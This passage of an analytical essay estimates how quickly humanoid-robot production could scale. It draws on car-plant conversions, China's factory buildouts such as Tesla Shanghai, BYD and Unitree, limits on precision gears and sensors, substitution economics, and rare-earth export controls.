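A bigger problem is that weight is a poor measure of manufacturing work. Much of a car's weight is in large castings, body panels and batteries. A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much but has 20 to 40 geared joints, and someone has to assemble, wire and calibrate each one. Todd's 50% allowance would have to cover this extra work.

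Denain and Rivière instead estimate capacity from floor space. They start from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, and assume it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. That gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. By this measure, a converted plant would make roughly 0.9 robots for each car it used to make, whereas Todd's calculation implies more than nine.

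The table shows how the estimate falls with each allowance.

| Assumption | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Same total weight as today's cars | 1.7 billion |
| Plants handle half as much weight | 840 million |
| Half of the plants keep making cars | 420 million |
| Floor space instead of weight, half of the plants | about 40 million |
| Today's supply of precision gears | 500,000 |

The last row is so low because a car plant mostly does final assembly. One reader of Todd's post objects that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, since a large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers that can fill an entire region. He also expects each robot to need a long calibration, and thinks the whole expansion would take 20 years. He gives no calculation for the 20 years, but he is right that an empty assembly hall can't make parts such as gears.

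A lack of floor space is unlikely to prevent the buildout in AI 2027. Making 12 million humanoids a year would take about 133 million square feet at the density Denain and Rivière assume. That is roughly 15% of the space the world's car factories would occupy if they made 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas plant. The estimate is based on a total of about 110 million square feet, or 5.5 million per plant. Tesla says the Texas plant has more than 10 million square feet of floor space, so about 11 plants would be enough. At their figure of 2,000 construction workers per plant, the construction workforce would fall from 40,000 to 22,000, unless the larger plants each needed more workers.

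The assumed density is a much larger source of uncertainty. RoboFab would have to produce 12 to 40 times its current output to match the calculation.

### What retooling involves

Retooling means refitting an existing factory to make a different product. The robot maker would keep the building, power supply, loading docks and transport links. It could also keep the paint shop, but humanoids need much less painting than cars. The presses and welding machines for car bodies would be even less useful.

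The company would have to replace most of the equipment in between. Conveyors and workstations are the wrong size. Fixtures, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, fit only the product they were designed for. A car plant's test stations check things like brakes and wheel alignment, while a robot maker needs stations that move every joint under load and calibrate the robot's sensors. The company would also need new suppliers for most of the parts.

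Even changing from one vehicle to another can mean emptying the plant. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert its three-million-square-foot factory in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol cars to an electric truck. It built the last of the old models on 17 December 2025 (MarkLines, *Ford Escape, Lincoln Corsair production ends at Louisville Assembly*), and by February only the shell of the plant was left (Newcomb, 2026, *Ford Fathom on Track*). According to Ford, crews removed nearly 25,000 tons of scrap metal, poured 230,000 square feet of concrete and installed 17,000 feet of conveyor for final assembly.

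Before Ford began converting its Louisville plant, a union forecast that the work would take eight to ten months (Ford Authority, 2025). Denain and Rivière cite this forecast as the actual conversion time. In August 2026, Ford expected to build its first prototypes with production-quality parts in the first quarter of 2027 and customer vehicles later that year. The gap between the last old car and the first of these prototypes would therefore be 12 to 15 months, and full production would take longer.

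Ford could probably have gone faster in an emergency. It was also introducing a new way of building vehicles, in which workers assemble the front, rear and battery sections separately before joining them. But it had already done much of the preparation an AI planner might do, such as having Louisville workers practise for months at a development centre in Michigan. Clearing the building took only about two months, so most of the time is going into installing and testing the new equipment.

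### Tesla's Optimus line in Fremont

Tesla's conversion of its Model S and Model X line is a more direct test, because it replaces cars with humanoid robots. Tesla built the last cars on the line in early May 2026 and dismantled it in 46 days, according to Noqta's *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days* (2026). By August it was making several hundred Optimus robots a week at Fremont, up from a few dozen in the second quarter, according to a report by The Information cited in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). It isn't clear how many of the August robots came off the new line, which Tesla was still installing in July.

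On 21 October, Musk said that Tesla had started "early production" and had installed the "vast majority" of a line able to make a million robots a year. He expected the line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). If he is right, full output will come at least 17 months after the last car. A million a year is about 20,000 a week, or 20 to 70 times the August rate if "several hundred" means 300 to 900 a week.

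Musk's previous forecasts are a reason to expect delays. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. Tesla also planned to be making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the summer of 2018 (Fortune, 2026).

The difficulties so far are mostly with parts. Lambert describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at volume. On Tesla's (2026) second-quarter earnings call, Musk said Optimus would be the hardest product the company had tried to scale up, because everything in it is new. An electric car could use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and windscreen, but Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The robots Tesla is making now aren't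 the version it plans to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

A superintelligence might solve many of these problems sooner. If it sped up the whole Fremont schedule fivefold, the work would take less than four months instead of 17. That would fit within AI 2027's timetable, provided suppliers could expand as quickly.

The Fremont line will also show which estimate of factory capacity is more accurate. Tesla is replacing a line that made 100,000 cars a year with one meant to make a million robots a year, or ten robots per car. That is close to Todd's ratio and about ten times what Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures imply. If Tesla reaches its target, making 12 million robots a year would require converting plants that make just over 1% of the world's cars. This would be more impressive if the plant also made many of the parts in-house, since parts production takes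 up space too.

Tesla is putting up a new building in Texas for its larger expansion. Construction began in late March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September (Zhou 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). The planned long-term capacity is ten million robots a year. At the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière derive from RoboFab, that would take about 11 times the floor space of Tesla's existing Texas plant, so either Tesla's plan is far too optimistic or RoboFab is a poor guide to what a large robot factory can do.

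### Ventilators and Pepper

The fastest recent conversions by carmakers were to make ventilators, which are much simpler than robots. In March 2020, when hospitals feared running out, General Motors teamed up with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. They fitted out a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, shipped the first machines about a month later and delivered 30,000 by the beginning of September. Ford worked with GE Healthcare to make another company's existing ventilator at a components plant in Michigan.

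GM's 30,000 ventilators in five months works out to about 6,000 a month, slightly more than the number of humanoids shipped worldwide per month in the third quarter of 2026. GM could move quickly because it was copying a finished design that people could assemble largely by hand, so it didn't have to wait for much specialised machinery. A robot maker could start the same way if it had a good design and enough parts. But a humanoid is much larger and harder to test than a ventilator, and making a million a month would take more than 160 plants with Kokomo's monthly output.

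Electronics companies have some experience with robots too. Foxconn, the contract manufacturer that assembles iPhones, built Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, for the Japanese company SoftBank. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before, after only 27,000 robots, because demand was weak. Pepper shows that a phone assembler can make a machine with a head and moving arms, but demand was too low to test how fast Foxconn could have expanded production. Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, agreed in 2025 to produce Apptronik's Apollo humanoid.

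Electronics manufacturers already assemble circuit boards, cameras and battery packs in enormous numbers, so they would be a natural choice to make a robot's head, computer and power system. Car-parts makers might be better at making load-bearing joints. A rapid conversion would therefore probably spread the work across several kinds of plant, which would make coordination harder but avoid having to fit everything into old car factories.

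### Purpose-built machines instead of humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that filling factories with humanoids is the wrong goal because they are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. Simpler machines already perform most of the movements in a factory, and each can repeat one motion millions of times.

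He gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or it could build a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain costs a hundredth as much as the robots and produces ten times the output, so output per dollar is 1,000 times higher. The numbers are made up, but the advantage is real and explains why bottling plants don't use robot hands to put on the caps.

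The drawback is that someone has to design and build all those devices, which is often the expensive part. Drexler expects AI to do the design work and produce instructions for the computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers that would make the parts. He thinks the crucial step is automating the design and construction of production machinery. He accepts that assembling one-off machines may still require human-like hands, but considers this a minor issue because such jobs are rare in normal production.

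They would be much more common in an industrial explosion. An economy that doubled every year would always be building factories and installing machines, and that work varies from site to site. People could do much of it at first, under AI direction, but humanoid robots would become more valuable as workers became scarce.

Specialised machines also make a factory harder to convert. Much of the equipment Ford scrapped at Louisville had presumably worked well for the old cars. If superintelligence kept improving its robot designs, a plant with general-purpose arms could often switch to the new version with a software update and a few new fixtures, while a chain of single-motion devices might need rebuilding. So it could make sense to start with flexible assembly, as GM did with ventilators, and build dedicated machinery once the design had settled.

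If Drexler is right, the number of robots built each month is a poor measure of industrial growth. Most of the new production machinery would be feeders, presses and conveyors, which aren't counted as robots. Humanoid output could stay far below AI 2027's figure of a million a month while factories' capacity to make other goods rose very quickly.

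## China's factory building as the best recent case

Converted plants could start a robot buildout, but a large buildout would probably need new factories too. China provides the best recent evidence of how quickly people can build them without superintelligence. Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months for a new Chinese factory in the best case, but say 10 to 12 months is more usual. One of their main examples is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai.

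### Tesla's Shanghai plant

The best-known figure for this plant, 168 days, covers only part of the project. It is the number of working days between the permits and the electricity connection, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. The magazine converts this to about six months, but with five-day weeks it would be nearly eight. The connection supplied only enough power for preliminary production. The grid company still had to increase the supply eightfold before the plant could run at capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Chinese Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply*.

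The table covers the whole project. The dates up to the first deliveries come mostly from the Shanghai news site SHINE, and the later ones from Tesla and the city's commerce commission.

| Stage | Date | Months from the start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the city government | July 2018 | 6 before |
| Approval to use the land | October 2018 | 3 before |
| Construction begins | 7 January 2019 | 0 |
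| Trial production | October 2019 | 9–10 |
| First 15 cars go to employees | 30 December 2019 | 12 |
| Sustained output of 250,000 cars a year | end of 2020 | 24 |
| Deliveries for the year reach 413,000 | end of November 2021 | 35 |

Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months from groundbreaking to a Shanghai plant ready for production, while Denain and Rivière give eight months to trial production. Either way, the ramp-up took longer than the construction. By the end of 2019, the plant had built just under 1,000 saleable cars, according to Tesla (2020), or about a day and a half of output at the rate it reached a year later. By then, the Model 3 line had sustained 250,000 cars a year, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2021). The 413,000 deliveries reported in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *Shanghai gigafactory boosts Tesla's global delivery speed* (2022) imply about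 450,000 a year, which matches the capacity planned for 2021 in China Daily's *Tesla raising capacity of gigafactory in Shanghai* (2021).

If every new robot factory followed this schedule, new factories would produce almost no robots in the first year. At five times the speed, the first deliveries would come after ten weeks and full output after five months, which fits within AI 2027's timetable.

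The plant also used parts made elsewhere. Tesla's factory in Nevada made drive units for it (Tesla, 2019), and local production of battery packs began only in late December 2019. By late 2021, 86% of the parts came from China.

Tesla's second factory in the same district, which makes large batteries for electricity grids, was only slightly faster. The company and the district took a month to agree on the project, and Tesla received its construction permit on 13 May 2024, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* (2024). Work began ten days later. The district government, Lin-gang Special Area, expected construction to take seven months, but the plant made its first product after nine, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. The car plant had taken about as long to reach trial production. Five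 years of experience and a cooperative government therefore did little to shorten the time to a first product, although Tesla may not have been trying to go as fast as possible.

### BYD's growth

BYD, the Chinese carmaker, is a better guide than a single plant to how quickly a whole company or industry can grow. The figures up to 2024 come from a compilation by Tridens Technology, and the 2025 figure comes from *2025 (Full Year) Global*.

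| Year | Vehicles produced | Multiple of previous year | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 455,073 | | |
| 2020 | 431,954 | 0.95 | −23,000 |
| 2021 | 747,540 | 1.73 | +316,000 |
| 2022 | 1,881,669 | 2.52 | +1,134,000 |
| 2023 | 3,045,231 | 1.62 | +1,164,000 |
| 2024 | 4,304,073 | 1.41 | +1,259,000 |
| 2025 | 4,537,356 | 1.05 | +233,000 |

BYD's output rose sevenfold from 2020 to 2023, doubling about every 13 months. Growth was fastest in 2022, at a rate that would double output every nine months. The early totals include petrol cars, which BYD stopped making in March 2022, according to Argus Media's *China's BYD posts record-high EV output, sales in 2024*. Its output of electric and hybrid cars therefore grew faster than the table shows, partly because they were replacing petrol cars.

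The last column gives less support to the fast view. From 2022 to 2024, BYD's annual output rose by 1.1 to 1.3 million vehicles each year. This growth was nearly linear, whereas an industrial explosion requires the yearly increase to grow with the industry.

BYD's slowdown in 2025 may reflect demand more than any limit on building. Ang (2026) attributes it to growing competition in a saturated home market, and demand from a government buying robots for a military buildout wouldn't be limited in the same way. But no manufacturer of this size in the record kept doubling every nine months, let alone every two.

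BYD's expansion is impressive in absolute terms. If a humanoid needs about as much factory space as a car, as Denain and Rivière's figures suggest, ten companies expanding like BYD could together raise annual world output by about twelve million robots within a year. If Tesla is right that the factory space used to make one car can produce ten robots, a single company could achieve the same increase. Both calculations assume the companies have already spent years preparing for that expansion and can get enough parts.

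### China's humanoid makers

Humanoid production is growing faster than BYD did, but from a tiny base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). That was 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, or a doubling every five months. IDC puts the Chinese share at 78%, while TechNode reports 97%, so the size of China's lead depends on how researchers count.

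Forecasts are rising too. By October, IDC had raised its projection for 2030 from 510,000 humanoids to more than 750,000. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects 1.2 million. That would be 100,000 a month, a tenth of the rate in AI 2027.

Unitree shows how quickly one company can expand. It built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, according to its prospectus (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*), after selling only about 400 in the previous two years combined. By 12 August 2026 its lifetime total was about 18,000 (Gasgoo, 2026, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*), which implies that it built roughly 12,000 in the first seven months or so of 2026, about twice as many as in all of 2025. The average price of its humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023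 to $25,000 in 2025 (eWeek, *Humanoid Robots Go Public*).

UBTECH, which makes larger humanoids for factories, sold 1,079 full-size machines in 2025. Its revenue from them, including services, works out to about 760,000 yuan ($110,000) each. By the end of 2025 it could make more than 6,000 a year, nearly six times what it had sold, so factory capacity doesn't seem to be its main limit.

Few of Unitree's robots do factory work. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and commercial uses such as demonstrations another 17.4%. That leaves 9% for industry. But Unitree says in its prospectus, as quoted by Live in the Future, that 50–70% of its industrial revenue came from robots that guide visitors around company premises. If that range applies to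 the same period, manufacturing and inspection made up only about 3–4% of humanoid revenue.

AgiBot has a wider range of customers. More than 300 of its robots perform and guide visitors at a theme park in Hengqin, and another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores. At a factory in Nanchang, a wheeled AgiBot model tests tablets at the speed of the production line. UBTECH's robots have sorted, assembled and inspected parts, but on trial lines.

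### Why China builds quickly

Denain and Rivière emphasise supplier clusters. Robot makers, their suppliers and their customers often work in the same Chinese manufacturing districts, so they can test and change a part much faster than Japanese suppliers whose customers are far away. An expert cited in a state media report, People's Daily Online's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), says China's large domestic market also helps.

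The clusters probably lower costs as well. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while Western companies spent $90,000–100,000 to produce each pilot-stage robot. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the Western figure covers all production costs and applies to robots made in very small numbers.

Unitree relies less on outside suppliers. It says it develops and makes more than 90% of its core components itself, according to China Daily. This helps in a rapid buildout because one company can redesign a joint and its production line together, but the company also has to expand its parts factories as fast as its assembly lines.

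Chinese officials can remove other delays when they want a project. The public consultation on the environmental impact of the first phase of Tesla's Shanghai factory lasted ten working days, and Chinese banks lent the company $1.4 billion, according to *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a Wikipedia article copied on iiab.live. The state grid company laid 55 kilometres of cable in six months. Ivan Su, a Morningstar analyst, was surprised by how little time the approvals took. "When they want to, they can push things through very quickly," he told Bloomberg Businessweek.

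Tesla was unusually favoured, so its experience may not be typical. But the special economic zones in AI 2027 would presumably get at least as much help. Robot makers already get some of this help. Unitree's application to list on the Shanghai stock exchange passed the listing committee in a record 73 days, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The company expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan.

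Denain and Rivière also credit Chinese parts makers' willingness to accept low margins and invest aggressively. Unitree's gross margin was 60% in 2025, though its suppliers and competitors may have lower margins. Companies that accept low profits can build capacity before demand exists, which would be useful at the start of a buildout, but buyers with enough money could achieve the same result by paying for factories in advance.

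### What other countries could copy

Tesla's factory in Germany shows how much construction speed depends on location. Tesla announced the factory in November 2019, and DW reported a planned initial output of 250,000 cars a year, the rate the Shanghai plant reached at the end of 2020. Seventeen months after the announcement, the German plant was still under construction, according to Manufacturing Magazine (2021). Seventeen months after Tesla's agreement with the city of Shanghai, the plant there was about to deliver its first cars. Tesla was building for a similar product in both places, so the difference must come largely from approvals, builders, suppliers and the pandemic, which began soon after the German announcement.

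Factory designs are easier to copy. In 2019, Tesla was already using lessons from Shanghai to install a new line in Fremont, California, ahead of schedule. It expected the line to cost about half as much per unit of capacity as its older Model 3 production system in the US. The Shanghai plant had cost about 65% less than that system, so most of the saving seems to have carried over to California within a year, although the new line had the advantage of an existing factory.

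It is harder to judge whether a Chinese company can take its methods abroad. BYD has opened plants in Thailand, Brazil and Hungary, and local staff in Thailand now make complete vehicles on their own, according to Gasgoo's *BYD wraps up 2025*. That suggests foreign workers can learn the process. But BYD didn't start producing cars in Europe until March 2026, according to Inovev's *The BYD group sold 4.6 million vehicles in 2025*, three years after its output in China began to exceed 200,000 vehicles a month.

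Inovev counts all of BYD's 2025 sales as Chinese-made, which conflicts with Gasgoo's account but suggests that the foreign plants were still small. BYD could serve foreign buyers by exporting, so the delay is a poor measure of how long it takes to build a factory abroad. Customers outside mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan provided 39% of its revenue in 2025, up from 29% a year earlier, according to BYD's *Annual Report 2025*. Humanoid makers are only starting to move production overseas. UBTECH plans its first foreign robot plant in Almaty, Kazakhstan.

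A government could offer land, loans and quick approvals as soon as it decided to, and an AI could send a factory design anywhere, but a dense network of suppliers would take much longer to reproduce. In AI 2027, the United States and China are military rivals, so the American zones might not have access to the Chinese suppliers that make humanoids cheap today. China's speed is therefore better evidence for a rapid Chinese buildout than for an American one.

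### How each side can use the record

People who expect a fast buildout can argue that a superintelligence should at least match China's record. Human managers took a car plant from an empty site to 250,000 cars a year in two years, and Unitree doubled its yearly humanoid output in about seven months. They also had to find paying customers. With guaranteed demand and an AI coordinating hundreds of projects, it would be surprising if the work took as long.

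Sceptics can reply that these projects depended on experience the companies already had. Unitree was founded in 2016 and sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025. Hernández Dalas thinks the four-legged robots gave it much of the manufacturing base for its humanoids. AgiBot told Global Times that designing a robot for mass production, setting up supply chains and controlling quality are separate problems from building a working prototype. BYD was making more than 400,000 vehicles a year before its rapid expansion began.

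Tesla had also learned from its mistakes making the Model 3 in the United States, where it automated too much of the battery and final assembly work and had to bring back manual processes. By the time it built the Shanghai plant, it knew which processes worked. A superintelligence might find such mistakes through simulation or by running many small trials at once, but if it were building a humanoid with new joints and hands, it would start with much less experience than Tesla had in Shanghai.

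## Precision parts and raw materials: does the scarcest input set the pace?

A new factory produces little if it runs short of parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant at first used drive units from Nevada, and a robot plant would likewise depend on companies that make gears, screws, sensors and magnets. Some of these industries are tiny, and their products must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

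### How one part can limit output

Suppose every robot needs exactly the same list of parts. If the world makes S of a part each year and each robot needs n of them, there are enough for S/n robots. The most robots anyone can build is the smallest of these ratios:

output = min(S₁/n₁, S₂/n₂, S₃/n₃, …)

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after the inventor of the input-output table. The part with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint.

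In Denain and Rivière's parts list, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, gear units that carry heavy loads in joints like the thighs, and their supply limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, set the same limit, because each humanoid needs four and the world makes about 2 million a year. Doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would therefore not increase robot output.

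The table gives the limits for the other important parts. Strain wave gears are compact reducers for wrists and fingers, encoders measure a joint's angle, and roller screws are precision screws for heavy loads. The last column compares each limit with AI 2027's rate of 12 million robots a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply | If reducer output grows tenfold | Growth in supply needed for 12 million |
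|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 5 million | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5 million | 24-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each | 2.5 million each | 4.8-fold |
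| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3.75 million | 3.2-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

If makers of all three kinds of reducer expanded tenfold, humanoid output could rise only 2.5-fold, to 1.25 million robots, because torque sensors and encoders would run out. With enough of both, roller screws would limit output to 1.5 million. Using all the new reducers would take four times as many sensors and encoders, more than three times as many roller screws and twice as many other screws.

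These limits are too high in one respect, since they assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply. But Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated production of the parts below the reducers, because public data are scarce.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible by 2030. AI 2027 requires a 24-fold increase, which is within that range, but in about one year instead of three, so reducer output would have to double every 2.6 months. If superintelligence could make the three-year expansion five times faster, it would take about seven months.

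### The cost of better hands

Denain and Rivière's humanoid has fairly simple hands. They estimate that dexterous hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives Tesla's Optimus 50 actuators across both hands, half of Denain and Rivière's figure for the hands, and another 28 in the body.

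The basic humanoid uses 12 strain wave gears. If each hand actuator also needed one, a robot with 50 hand actuators would need 62, and today's supply would be enough for about 194,000 robots. With 100 hand actuators per robot, it would be enough for about 107,000. Denain and Rivière warn that existing strain wave factories may not be able to make enough gears that fit in fingers, though designers could use other kinds of small gear there.

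Better software could reduce this demand. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and most work in warehouses and light manufacturing doesn't need a fully dexterous hand. A superintelligence that could do good work with simple hands would eliminate the need for more reducers than most gear makers could add in a year.

### When something else can fill the gap

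The fixed list of parts is an extreme assumption. In most of the economy, people who run short of one input can use more of another, at some cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. When σ is zero, nothing can replace the scarce input, and the input with the smallest ratio of supply to the amount needed per unit of output limits production.

Suppose an input normally makes up a share s of costs, and its supply falls to a fraction q of the normal amount while everything else stays the same. With a standard production function, output relative to normal is

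Y = [s × q^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table shows the result when an input makes up 10% of costs and its supply is a tenth of what producers need.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 10% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 79% |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in a model of the whole American economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, and call the tasks with the lowest output weak links. Part of their evidence is the history of computing. Computers became enormously more powerful after 2000, yet their owners' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have grown.

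Their model gives a simple formula for the most that automation of some tasks could achieve. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share paid for work done at a computer, would raise output by a little under a fifth. Infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would raise it only 3.6-fold.

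Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

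This is a serious argument against expecting huge growth from AI that only does office work. It applies less directly to a robot buildout, because the weak links in the model are jobs done by humans, who improve slowly. When machines can do every task, growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model too. So we can't use their dates to estimate how long reducers would hold back an economy with superintelligence and capable robots.

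Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. A superintelligence would presumably do this better than any company. But the short-run elasticity for robot parts may be even lower than 0.3, because extra cameras can't replace a missing knee gear. Substitution mostly requires a new design, which then needs its own production line.

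### Why gear and screw makers expand slowly

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière point out that gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, where chipmakers work to nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. But a steel part 100 millimetres long grows by more than a micrometre if it warms by one degree Celsius, so a skilled setter has to allow for the temperature of the machine as well as the wear on the grinding wheel.

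Screws pose similar problems. Their shafts require high-precision grinding, with tolerances of under ten micrometres, according to *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, a guide from the machine-tool maker EMAG. The version of the screw that suits humanoids has a long, narrow nut with an internal thread that is hard for a tool to reach. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining*, a review of ways to cut, roll and grind these threads, attributes low quality and slow production to this difficulty.

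A parts maker that wants to expand has to buy grinding machines and measuring equipment, and its parts then have to pass long qualification tests before a robot maker will use them. McKinsey considers strain wave gears harder to scale up than cycloidal ones, because they need tighter tolerances and fewer companies make them. In Denain and Rivière's figures for current supply, cycloidal gears are the scarcer of the two. Both could be right if strain wave gears become the limit later, after the others have expanded.

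Torque sensors are slow to make for a different reason. Workers have to calibrate each one precisely, with little automation, and the car industry has no factories making a similar product that could switch to making these sensors.

Chinese companies can already make good reducers, but they have trouble making thousands of identical ones. In 证券时报's *人形机器人商业化提速 国产精密减速器需跨过一致性门槛*, Shi Zhaoyao, who chairs China's standards committee for reducers, calls consistency in mass production a major challenge. Companies also lack common tests for a joint's accuracy, lifetime, heat and noise, so each repeats the others' work. China has since revised its standards for strain wave gears for the first time in more than three decades, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). The new standards take effect in April 2027.

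Automation is improving too. In April 2026 the Chinese company Quanzhibo opened a line that finishes a complete joint every 90 seconds, and 96% of them pass on the first attempt. Running nonstop, it would make about 336,000 good joints a year, enough for 12,000 humanoids with 28 joints each. Matching AI 2027's rate would take about 1,000 such lines, plus the machines that make the gears inside the joints. A government that could build 20 assembly plants the size of car factories could probably pay for this equipment too.

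Suppliers are reluctant to add capacity largely because they doubt the demand. McKinsey notes that humanoid makers can't yet promise to buy large volumes for years ahead, and that their designs keep changing. Money is a smaller obstacle. Global Times cites an estimate that the whole Chinese market for strain wave gears was worth 3.8 billion yuan ($570 million) in 2025. Ford is spending more than three times that to convert one factory.

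Gear makers have good reason to be careful about building new factories. *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* reports that customers of Harmonic Drive Systems, a leading maker of strain wave gears, had spent nearly three years running down excess stocks. A factory built just before that period would have stood partly idle. A government could remove this risk for gear makers by paying for new factories itself, as the United States did for aircraft plants in the 1940s. The new factories would still have to wait for grinding machines and test results.

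### Magnets and China's export controls

A robot's motors need to be small and strong, so most use magnets that contain rare-earth metals. China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the capacity to refine the metals and process magnets, according to McKinsey. This gives the Chinese government a way to slow an American buildout even if there are enough magnets in the world.

Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. McKinsey reports that Elon Musk has blamed magnet supply for problems with Optimus production. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five elements and covered some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths.

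After a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, China suspended the October controls for a year. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended it only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences are still in force.

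Another set of controls affects the tools that make reducers. Manufacturers grind hardened steel with wheels that contain superhard materials, and China has a general ban on selling certain superhard materials to the United States. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027. However, China still prohibits sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The American zones in AI 2027 exist for a military buildup, so that prohibition could apply to them even during a trade truce.

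Building the parts in the United States would only partly solve the problem. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a standard robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build there as in China, and says that even American-made components rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials. In an emergency, the higher cost would hardly matter, but the dependence on China still would. A buildout in China would face neither the higher cost nor the dependence on another country's parts and materials.

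### Lithium, copper and new mines

The amount of material needed depends on whether the goal is AI 2027's 12 million robots a year or the billion a year that Todd and Kokotajlo discuss. The table assumes that each humanoid has a two-kilowatt-hour battery and contains a quarter of a kilogram of lithium, 5 kilograms of copper and 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets. These are round numbers, and real designs will vary. The table compares the resulting demand with yearly world production of roughly 250,000 tons of lithium, 23 million tons of copper and 250,000 tons of rare-earth magnets.

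| Material | Share of world output for 10 million robots a year | For 1 billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1% | 100% |
| Copper | 0.2% | 22% |
| Rare-earth magnets | 12% | 12 times world output |

Denain and Rivière's figure for batteries leads to the same conclusion as the lithium row. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and a billion robots would need a full year's production.

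At ten million robots a year, the makers could buy their lithium and copper with little effect on other industries. Kokotajlo's remark that no mineral he looked into came close to being an obstacle holds up well at this scale, although the robots would need 12% of the world's magnets, a substantial amount to find in one year. The remark holds up badly at a billion robots a year, because lithium production would have to double just to supply them, and magnet production would have to grow 13-fold if existing users kept their current supply.

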